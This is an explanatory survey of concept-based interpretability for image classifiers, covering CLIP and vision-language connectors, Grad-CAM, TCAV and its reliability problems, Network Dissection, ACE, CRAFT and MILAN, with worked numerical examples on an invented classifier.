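# Describing what an image classifier has learned in words: concept-based explanation, captioning, and connecting features to a language model

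## Image classifiers, their features, and the models that link images to text

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Most current classifiers are neural networks that work in two stages. The encoder, which makes up nearly all of the network, turns the picture into a list of numbers called features. The classification head, a single final layer, turns the features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Training adjusts the features until the answers are correct, and nobody chooses what the features stand for, so a classifier can be accurate while its makers cannot tell which properties of a picture it depends on.

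Researchers have tried several ways of putting features into words. Some test whether a chosen concept, such as "striped", has its own direction in feature space, while others search a network for units or directions and name them afterwards. Some build classifiers that base their decisions on named concepts. Others map features into a space shared with text, or train a small network that passes features to a language model. Researchers have also trained models to write sentences that justify a prediction. Much of this work builds on models that already link images with text.

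### Encoder, features and head

Write x for the picture and f for the encoder, so that f(x) is the vector of features. The head holds one weight vector w(c) for each class c and computes that class's score, its logit, as

logit(c) = w(c) · f(x) + b(c)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products; b(c) is a constant. The features are a convenient place to start describing a classifier because only a weighted sum follows them. *TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) takes its features from the layer before the head. Its classifier is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and keeps a vector for each, so the features form a table of 577 rows with 768 numbers each.

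An invented classifier, far smaller than any real one, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Its encoder produces three features, (bird shape, water, branches), and its logit for "waterbird" is

1 × shape + 2 × water + 0 × branches

A picture with features (1, 1, 1) scores 3. The bird's shape adds one point, the water adds two, and the branches add none, even though the encoder detects them. Setting the water feature to 0 lowers the score to 1, while setting the branches feature to 0 leaves it at 3. Real features do not come with labels such as "water" or "branches", and finding those labels is the hard part.

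Waterbirds is a real dataset with the same problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues describe it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A standard network trained on these 4,795 images reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. This suggests that the network relied on a spurious cue, which is a property that often occurs with a class in the training data but isn't part of what defines the class.

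Many of the methods compare vectors by direction. A dot product grows with the length of the two vectors as well as with their agreement, and cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the invented features (1, 1, 1) and weights (1, 2, 0), the logit is their dot product, 3. The vectors' lengths are √3 and √5, so the cosine is about 0.77. Doubling every feature would double the logit to 6 but leave the cosine unchanged.

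### CLIP: scoring how well an image and a text match

A vision-language model is trained on images and text together. One kind scores how well a text fits an image. Its best-known example is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for texts, each followed by a linear map into a common space.

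Training is contrastive, meaning that the model learns to tell true pairs from false ones. Each step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Of the N × N results, N belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. The loss, the quantity that training lowers, is for image i

−log [ exp(k × cos(image i, text i)) / Σⱼ exp(k × cos(image i, text j)) ]

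where the sum runs over all texts in the batch and k is a scaling factor that the model also learns. The loss is small only if the image lies closer to its own text than to the others. A mirror-image term does the same for each text against all images. With batches of 32,768 pairs, every image competes against 32,767 wrong texts at each step. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict captions word by word, but that approach learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, far more slowly.

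To classify an image with CLIP, one writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector. The text encoder thus produces the classifier's head, with each sentence vector replacing a w(c). The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. It was weak at counting objects and at detecting tumours in lymph node tissue. Ambiguous single words could also mislead it, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

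CLIP can also compare an image with a description instead of a class name. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, used a language model to list visible traits of each class, such as a tiger's stripes, and averaged CLIP's scores for those traits. An image of the wrong animal can still score highly. Two of the ten best matches for "lion, which has tawny or golden fur" were Chow Chow dogs. The scores are also always computed from CLIP's own features. A classifier trained only on labels has no text encoder, so sentences have no position in its feature space.

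### Models that write text from an image

Unlike CLIP, which can only score text that someone supplies, generative vision-language models write the text themselves. Later sections often mention two of them, the captioning model BLIP (2022) and LLaVA (2023).

Most such models contain a language model. The language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each token, and computes from the sequence of vectors a probability for every possible next token. Repeating this step produces text. The computation can use any vectors of the right length, not only those from the lookup table, so an image can be supplied as vectors too.

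Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, used this in a system called Frozen. A linear map turns the image encoder's output into n vectors i₁ … iₙ, each as long as a token vector, and these go in front of the text. The probability of a caption with tokens y₁, y₂, … is then

log p(caption | image) = Σₗ log p(yₗ | i₁, …, iₙ, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁)

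so that every word depends on the image vectors and on the words before it. Two image vectors worked better than one or four. The language model, with 7 billion parameters, stayed frozen, that is, unchanged. The training signal passed back through it to the image encoder, which learned to produce vectors that made the language model write the right caption. The technique extends prefix tuning, in which a learned but constant run of vectors steers a language model towards one task. In Frozen the run of vectors changes with the image.

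*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder and keeps it frozen throughout training. A single matrix W maps the image features Z into the language model's space of token vectors, H = W × Z. The first stage of training updates only W, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. The second updates both W and the language model, using 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about pictures. GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the pictures. Different groups call the component between the encoder and the language model a projector, a connector or an adapter; Taghanaki and colleagues call it a translator.

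This layout is still in use. BLIP-2 used a more elaborate connector, the Q-Former, but according to *LLaVA Steering* (2024), later models in the BLIP, Qwen-VL and InternVL families largely gave it up. *VisionPangu* (2026) takes its encoder from InternVL3, a 2025 model, and replaces LLaVA's matrix with a small multilayer network. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, October 2026) joined a frozen encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a frozen text-only language model of 743 billion, by training a translator of only 50 million. The vectors the translator produces are at first unlike the language model's text vectors. The average image vector and the average text vector have a cosine similarity of 0.02 at the language model's input and 0.91 by layer 77. Some newer models, including Gemma 4 12B, have no separate encoder and feed patches of pixels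 to the language model through a light embedding layer.

In all these designs, the language model also draws on its own knowledge of what people usually write, and a common way to measure how much this contributes is to remove the image. Frozen answered 29.5% of the questions correctly on VQAv2, a test of questions about pictures, and a version trained with blacked-out images answered 26.2%. Lee and colleagues' system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, and 42.3% without the images, where guessing would give 12.2%. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, followed a small encoder-free model through training on images of documents. Its loss on the accompanying text fell from 2.35 to 1.52, but replacing the image with a plain grey one never raised the loss by more than 0.11, so nearly all the improvement was in predicting language. Larger public models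 without an encoder make much more use of the arrangement of the image, but the result is a good reason not to take fluent and plausible text as proof that it came from the image.

### Heat maps show where, not what

The usual tools for explaining a classifier's decision produce pictures instead of words. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, is among the best known. The last convolutional layer of a network holds many small grids of numbers, called feature maps, each recording how strongly some learned pattern responds at each location. Grad-CAM asks how much the logit of class c would change if the values in map Aᵏ rose slightly, and averages that over the map's Z locations:

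αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂logit(c) / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds the maps together with these weights, sets negative values to zero and lays the result over the picture:

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aᵏ)

Heat maps can help researchers find bias in a classifier's training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on images from a search engine to tell doctors from nurses, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a test set. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers found that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added images of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test.

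The sum over k also loses information about how much each map contributed. Suppose one map responds to blue and another to ripples. A patch of lake to which blue contributes 1.5 and ripples 0.5 gets the same heat as one where the contributions are reversed. Selvaraju and colleagues noted a similar limitation in their own map, which locates the cat but doesn't show why the network calls it a "tiger cat". They added a finer, pixel-level map that shows the stripes, but a person must still decide what the highlighted pixels have in common.

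A map of the image regions that influenced a classifier may not show what the network recognised there. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show a map for a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, that highlights the black eye and red stripe on its head, and point out that colour, shape or both might have mattered. In *Visual-TCAV* (2024), Grad-CAM maps for celebrity photographs look so similar that one can hardly tell whether the network had learned "beard", "lipstick" or "suit". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints nearly identical maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in one photograph of a dog. Some methods do not even reliably show which regions mattered. *Towards falsifiable interpretability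 research* (2020) describes a test in which many methods produced almost identical maps after the experimenters had reset the network's parameters to random values.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested with 1,150 participants whether heat maps help people predict a classifier's answers. Participants saw pictures with the classifier's answers, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its answers on new pictures without maps. For a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, participants trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of the answers correctly after the last session, against 62.9% for those trained without maps. For an ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, none of the six methods tested helped. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because the maps show where the important features are but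 not what they are. A map that marks a fox's ear, for example, doesn't show whether its pointedness or its width counts. In support, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This is a correlation across three datasets, so the explanation is likely but not established.

### Three questions about one picture

Words could supply the "what", but a sentence about a picture can describe what is in the image, what the features contain, or what the decision uses. Suppose the invented classifier receives a photograph of a duck on a pond, under some branches, with a red boat behind it. A full description of the image includes the boat. The features (1, 1, 1) contain shape, water and branches, but not the boat. The decision uses the shape and the water, and gives the water twice as much weight.

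The features can contain something that the image does not, as when an encoder registers "water" where there is only a blue tarpaulin. The features can also change without affecting the decision about a class. It follows from the head's formula that a change at right angles to w(c) leaves the logit of class c unchanged, however clearly a person could read that change off the features. Achtibat and colleagues likewise warn that an image that strongly activates a unit does not always show what the network uses that unit for.

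A strong multimodal model asked about a picture can describe the picture but not what the classifier has learned, because the classifier plays no part in the exchange. Taghanaki and colleagues therefore separate image captioning, for which they use BLIP, from feature captioning, in which the language model receives only the vector under study. On the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa and colleagues' standard network reached 60.0% accuracy on the worst group, while networks trained to minimise the loss on that group instead of the average loss reached 86.0% with early stopping. A multimodal model given one of the test photographs would describe the same bird over the same water, whichever network was being studied.

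## Testing for chosen concepts with concept activation vectors

One way to describe a classifier in words is to pick a concept, such as "striped", and test whether the network's decisions respond to it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method for this, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They argued that users should be able to test any concept that matters to them, even if nobody had it in mind when training the network, without retraining the network or being experts in machine learning. For example, a doctor may want to know whether a diagnosis depends on tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and an auditor may want to know whether a classifier of occupations depends on gender.

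Kim and colleagues also wanted the answer to be a single number for a whole class. Heat maps explain one picture at a time, and the user cannot choose which concepts the maps pick up. In TCAV the user defines a concept by collecting pictures of it, which is easier than defining "striped" in words and works for concepts that have no label in the training data.

### From example pictures to a score

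The user chooses a layer of the network, either the one that produces the features or an earlier one, and collects a set of pictures that show the concept and a set chosen at random. Here f(x) denotes the layer's output for picture x, and h denotes the rest of the network, which computes the logit of the class under study from that output.

A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. It looks for a vector v and a constant d such that

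v · f(x) + d > 0

for pictures with the concept, while the same sum is negative for the random pictures. The points where the sum equals zero form a flat boundary. The vector v stands at right angles to that boundary and points towards the concept's side. Scaled to length 1, it is the concept activation vector (CAV).

The separator's accuracy on new pictures gives a first indication of whether the layer contains the concept. In the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, separators for colours were accurate at every layer, while those for objects and people improved towards the end. To find out whether the decision uses the concept, TCAV takes a tiny step from f(x) in the direction of v and measures how the logit changes:

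S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the logit changes with each entry of the layer's output. If the sensitivity S(x) is positive, a small step towards the concept raises the logit. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this happens:

TCAV score = (number of class pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of class pictures)

A score near 1 means that the concept pushes almost every picture towards the class, and a score near 0 usually means that it pushes them away. A score around 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

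Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore train the separator many times, typically 500, with a new set of random pictures each time. They keep the concept only if a two-sided t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the scores with those of CAVs trained only on random pictures, which gives each layer its own baseline. A user can also replace the random pictures with pictures of competing concepts, such as "dotted" and "meshed" when testing for "striped". The result, called a relative CAV, is better suited to fine distinctions.

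### TCAV on the invented classifier

The invented classifier gives shape, water and branches the weights 1, 2 and 0, so the gradient of its "waterbird" logit is (1, 2, 0) for every picture. If the separators found each concept's direction perfectly, the results would be these:

| Concept | CAV | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird shape | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Water | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
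| Branches | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

A separator can detect branches without error, but the logit's sensitivity to them is 0, so TCAV distinguishes what the features contain from what the logit depends on. The score is cruder than the sensitivity because it counts only how many sensitivities are above zero. Water therefore gets the same score as shape despite having twice the weight, and branches get the same score as a concept that counts against the class.

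Real CAVs are never exact, so one run might give roughly (0.02, 0.01, 1) for branches and the next (−0.01, −0.02, 1). The sensitivities are then 0.04 and −0.05, and the score falls from 1 to 0. Over hundreds of runs, the average score would be close to 0.5, and the concept would normally fail the t-test and be discarded.

The sensitivity to water is also 2 for a duck on dry sand, with features (1, 0, 0). TCAV measures how the logit would respond to more water, not how much water contributed to the decision about that duck.

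### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Red mattered for classifying fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The tests also linked "female" to the class "apron" and a particular race to "ping-pong ball", although neither network had labels for gender or race. For "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts tested. These results are plausible, but nobody knows which concepts these networks actually use.

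To create a test with a known answer, the researchers built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom of each picture. In one version, the caption always named the class. In the others, each caption had a set probability of being replaced by a random word. They trained four networks, each with a different probability of random captions, and then tested them on pictures without captions. The more a network had relied on the captions rather than the rest of the picture, the worse it should do on this test.

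For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. This is good evidence that TCAV can detect which of two cues a network uses. However, the two cues were very different, so they were easier to separate than, say, regular and irregular streaks on the skin.

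Kim and colleagues then showed heat maps from two of these networks to 50 people recruited online. Each participant did six tasks, covering three classes and two kinds of map. In each task they saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The ratings identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and participants were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This is a poor result for heat maps, because the caption was always in the same place and the maps only had to show which part of the image the network used. No comparison group saw TCAV scores, so the study doesn't measure how well people understand them.

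In the medical case, a network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the concepts that doctors use for diagnosis had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For grade 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2. The network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2, and the doctor the researchers consulted wanted it to give this sign less weight. TCAV thus revealed a possible cause of a known error, but the researchers did not test this by changing the network.

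### Whether a CAV stands for its label

TCAV needs example pictures of every concept. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that Broden, a common source of these pictures, has about 50 per concept on average. Experts have to label the pictures for medical concepts. Later sections describe CAVs made from text, which don't need pictures, and methods that discover concepts automatically.

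A more serious difficulty is that the example pictures usually have more in common than the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this for 148 kinds of object in a ResNet-50. For "horse", they trained an ordinary separator on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then trained a second separator using horse-free pictures that the first had misclassified as "horse" as its examples of the concept, so none of its training pictures contained a horse. Across all the concepts, separators trained this way still recognised the real objects with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the CAVs of "sink" and "toilet".

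High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a CAV matches its label. The CAV for "car" also responded to roads and vegetation. Suppose that the user's pictures of branches for the invented classifier often have birds in them. The CAV might then point along (0.5, 0, 1), which gives a positive sensitivity and a TCAV score of 1 for branches, even though that feature has zero weight.

Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and studied it with Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn shapes. In one version, every combination of colour and shape was equally common, and the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles" were high only for stripes and triangles. In another version, only triangles could be red, and "red" also got a high score. The network had classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so the researchers concluded that it probably did not use red. That conclusion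 is reasonable but not certain, since every red object in this version is a triangle and a network could use colour as extra evidence without making a mistake.

Their test on skin cancer shows how hard entanglement can be to notice. They trained a network to detect melanoma and built CAVs from 70 pictures per concept. Separators for the medical concepts reached only 50–65% accuracy with random pictures as the contrast, and 60–75% with pictures that experts had marked as lacking the concept. The TCAV scores looked sensible, since irregular structures counted towards malignancy and the results were mostly consistent across layers. But the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other. They suspect that the shared contrast pictures caused this, and they concluded that the scores had no usable meaning.

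The separator itself can add a further error. Suppose that glare raises the water feature and the branches feature by the same random amount. Subtracting water from branches cancels the glare, so the best separator has a normal along (0, −1, 1). Its sensitivity is about −1.4, and branches now seem to count against "waterbird". Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, replace the separator with a difference of averages:

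v = mean of f(x) with the concept − mean of f(x) without it

Here the glare averages out, which leaves (0, 0, 1) and a sensitivity of 0. This was tested on artificial pictures of birds in which a single part, such as the wing or beak, determined the class. A network had to use that part, so the correct TCAV score was far from 0.5. The difference of averages gave the most extreme score possible in all three networks, while the separators did so in only one.

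Averaging does not remove the birds from the pictures of branches, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues could hardly tell these CAVs from ordinary ones when they visualised them. They got better results by training the CAV with outlines of the object, so that it responds more to the car and less to the road. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts existing CAVs so that those of correlated concepts are at right angles to each other. These methods assume that the network represents the concepts separately. When red and triangles occurred only together in Elements, their CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for one concept, so the network may have had no separate direction for either.

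### Disagreement between layers, and dependence on position

The choice of layer can change the answer. Nicolson and colleagues asked when a step along a CAV v₁ in one layer has the same effect as a step along v₂ in a later layer. If g is the part of the network between the layers, this requires

g(a + v₁) = g(a) + v₂

for every output a of the earlier layer. They proved that this is possible only if g is a linear function plus one that repeats itself exactly every v₁, which is very unlikely in a real network. Even when they optimised v₂ directly to satisfy the equation, an error remained.

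In practice, "striped" had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" near the end of a ResNet-50 but no clear influence in earlier layers, although the separators were over 96% accurate in all of them. To find out how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues took the share p of layers whose score lies above the random baseline and computed

agreement = |2(p − 0.5)|

This measure is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 on ImageNet. But 23% of the values on Elements and 14% on ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest in those cases. Most conclusions would therefore hold at a different layer, but a user who tests only one layer cannot tell which ones.

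Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and suspect that each contains a different aspect of the concept. *GCAV* (2025) merges the CAVs from different layers into one, which also made the scores harder to manipulate. Altering the concept pictures to mislead the test raised the average score by 43%, compared with 62% for ordinary TCAV. But if the layers do contain different aspects, a merged vector hides a difference that the user might want to see. *E-TCAV* (2026) reports that the layers in a network's final block agree on five datasets. For the features just before the head, the derivative describes large steps as accurately as small ones, because the head is linear.

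CAVs can also depend on where the concept appears, because an ordinary CAV in a convolutional layer gives each location of the feature maps its own weights. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' study, the CAV for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly because those corners tend to show sky in outdoor scenes. Giving every location the same weights reduced this problem and brought the scores of "dog" for unrelated classes closer to 50%.

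A CAV's dependence on position can also be useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise striped triangles on the left of the image and made separate CAVs for stripes on the left and on the right. The left CAV had a high score, while the right one was often no different from the random baseline, which showed that the network's response to stripes depended on their position.

### Signs, sizes and repeated runs

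The jump between 0 and 1 in the branches example does not go away with more data. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The variance of the sensitivities falls at the same rate, but in most of their experiments the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant. If the true sensitivity is zero, a tiny error determines its sign, and because all pictures share the same CAV, many signs can flip together. Two runs on the same network can give TCAV scores of 0.7 and 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random pictures among many runs and averaging the scores, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

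Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree with this advice. They use all the pictures for one CAV and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

score = average over class pictures of Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

Here τ(x) is the standard deviation of S(x) across redraws of the example pictures, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. Under the paper's assumptions, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A neutral concept still produces unstable values, but they spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of jumping between them. For a single picture, this cuts the variance from 1/4 to 1/12. A flatter version of the curve matches the average of the many-runs method with about a third less variance.

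Schnoor and colleagues tested ten attributes and ten species of birds with 250 redrawn CAVs per setting. The original score was consistently the most variable, which is a strong argument for the gradual count. But the ranking of concepts hardly changed, and smoothing could not correct a CAV that pointed in the wrong direction. Their reference CAVs changed considerably depending on whether they balanced the example pictures by species.

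The gradual score doesn't measure the size of an effect either. As the number of pictures grows, τ shrinks and the score for any positive sensitivity approaches 1. If τ is 0.1, shape and water on the invented classifier get Φ(10) and Φ(20), both practically 1. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) uses a variant called *Robust TCAV* to study models that predict where species live. Robust TCAV applies a threshold of 0.05 to the sensitivities, which can screen out very weak effects but does not rank the remaining ones.

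*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages the sensitivities themselves, an option Kim and colleagues also mentioned. The averages are 1 for shape, 2 for water and 0 for branches, matching the weights. Each number is the change in the logit for a step of length 1 in feature space, which may be larger than any change in real pictures. If the water feature only varied between 0 and 0.1, its average sensitivity would still be 2, but water could change the logit by at most 0.2.

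## Finding units and directions first and naming them afterwards

TCAV can only test concepts that a user thinks of. The alternative is to find out what the network's units or directions respond to, then look for words to describe them. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) argued for this order because the number of possible concepts is unlimited and people may pick the wrong ones. When the researchers grouped fragments of basketball photographs by an ImageNet classifier's own features, the most important group showed the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Someone choosing concepts by hand would probably have tested balls, hoops and courts. The researchers also checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48.

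A unit, or neuron, is one entry of a layer's output or, in a convolutional layer, one whole feature map. A direction is a weighted combination of units, such as a CAV.

### Network Dissection: matching units to labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the places where a unit is active with regions that people had labelled. The labelled regions came from Broden, a dataset assembled for this purpose from several image collections. It has labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, and most of them apply to individual pixels. Broden later became a common source of concept pictures for TCAV.

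The method runs every picture through the network and sets a threshold for each unit k, which the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the dataset. It enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of the picture and marks the pixels above the threshold. If Mₖ(x) is the marked area in picture x and L_c(x) is the area labelled with concept c, the score is the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

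Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, 300 pixels carry the label "water", and 80 pixels belong to both groups. The score is 80 / (100 + 300 − 80) = 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its highest score for any concept was above 0.04, and named it after that concept. The threshold is low partly because each unit counts as active on only 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, even a unit active only inside it scores at most 0.1.

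In the networks studied, early layers contained mostly colour and texture detectors, and later layers had more detectors for objects and parts. Networks trained only to classify scenes developed many object detectors. A network trained to colour grey pictures had almost no colour detectors. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the names given to units, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units that people could interpret.

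Naming single units makes sense only if units are special compared with other directions. To test this, Bau and colleagues rotated the features of AlexNet's last convolutional layer at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones. A matching rotation in the next layer leaves every decision unchanged. In the invented classifier, one could replace shape and water with

r₁ = (shape + water) / √2 and r₂ = (water − shape) / √2

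and use the weights 2.12 and 0.71. A picture with shape 1 and water 1 still scores 3, but neither new unit stands for shape or water alone. In AlexNet, a full rotation removed 80% of the distinct concepts that had a detector. Training had therefore aligned concepts with individual units to some extent, although the classifier would have worked equally well without this. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also reports that units are more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of axes.

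Network Dissection examines every unit without anyone choosing what to test, but it can only give names that are in Broden. A unit that detects something else gets a poor score or the nearest available label. For example, it labelled one AlexNet unit "chequered" when people had described it as detecting windows, and another "crosswalk" when people had described it as detecting horizontal lines.

### ACE and CRAFT: finding recurring parts without words

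ACE, a method from Ghorbani and colleagues, finds concepts without starting from a vocabulary. It cuts 50 pictures of one class into segments at three sizes, so that textures, parts and whole objects can all appear. It passes each segment through the network separately and groups the segments into 25 clusters by their distance in feature space. It then keeps the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre, discards clusters that come from only a few pictures, and ranks the rest by TCAV score. The user has to name the resulting groups of segments.

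People found the groups coherent. Thirty participants correctly picked the odd one out among six images 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled ones. They agreed less on names. When they described a group in one word, an average of 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", a difference that matters when checking whether a classifier depends on faces.

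The groups also mattered to the classifier. The five most important concepts of each class were enough to reach about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. ACE sometimes splits what people would regard as one concept. For example, it separated wavy, calm and shiny sea.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, objected that ACE assigns each segment to only one cluster and that the filler around a segment can distort the features. CRAFT uses ordinary rectangular crops and allows each crop to contain several concepts. It collects the features of n crops in a matrix A, with one row per crop, and looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries:

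minimise ½ ‖A − U Wᵀ‖² subject to U ≥ 0, W ≥ 0

In this non-negative matrix factorisation, each column of W is a direction, and each row of U records how much of each direction a crop contains. Because nothing can be subtracted, the method has to build each crop by adding parts together.

The factorisation does not always have a unique solution. Suppose three crops in the invented classifier have the features (0, 2, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0). The directions (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), "water" and "bird shape", reproduce them exactly, but so do (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), "water" and "bird on water". If the bird never appears without water, the factorisation may not separate the two concepts.

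CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, passes the result through the rest of the network, and measures how much the logit Y varies. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis:

importance(i) = E[ Var(Y | all multipliers except the i-th) ] / Var(Y)

For the invented picture (1, 1, 1), shape contributes 1 unit of variance for every 4 from water, and branches contribute none. The indices are therefore 0.2 for shape, 0.8 for water and 0 for branches, whereas TCAV gave shape and water the same score. For the duck on dry sand, the index for water is 0 because there is no water to vary. In Fel and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, removing concepts in order of this index lowered the logit faster than removing them in order of TCAV score.

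If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their features again at an earlier layer to split the concept into sub-concepts. When participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, about 75% thought it fitted the sub-concept better.

Fel and colleagues repeated Colin and colleagues' prediction experiment with CRAFT. On huskies and wolves, participants were right 95.5% of the time in the last session, 11 percentage points more than with Grad-CAM. With only CRAFT's groups of crops, they were right 85.1% of the time, so most of the improvement over Grad-CAM came from also showing where each concept was in the picture. On the two kinds of fox, CRAFT helped no more than heat maps had, and participants scored 49.4% with it and 58.8% without it. Showing both what the concepts were and where they appeared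 was therefore not enough, although people may not have been able to tell from unnamed crops which property mattered.

### MILAN: captioning what activates a neuron

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) trained a captioning model to name neurons. Their method, MILAN, represents each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, masked to show only the active regions. The model then describes what these regions have in common.

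Existing caption datasets describe single scenes, so the researchers built MILANNOTATIONS. It covers about 20,000 units from seven vision models, including classifiers, image generators and a model trained without labels. Three people described each unit's image regions, for a total of about 60,000 descriptions.

An ordinary captioner tends to prefer safe, general phrases. MILAN therefore compares how likely a description d is for this neuron's regions E with how likely it is for any neuron:

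score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

A captioning network estimates the first probability, and a small language model estimates the second. The researchers set λ to 0.2. Suppose "animals" has probability 0.2 for these regions and 0.1 in general, while "grass near animals" has probability 0.1 for these regions and 0.001 in general. Ordinary captioning chooses "animals". MILAN scores "animals" at −1.15 and "grass near animals" at −0.92, so it chooses the more specific description.

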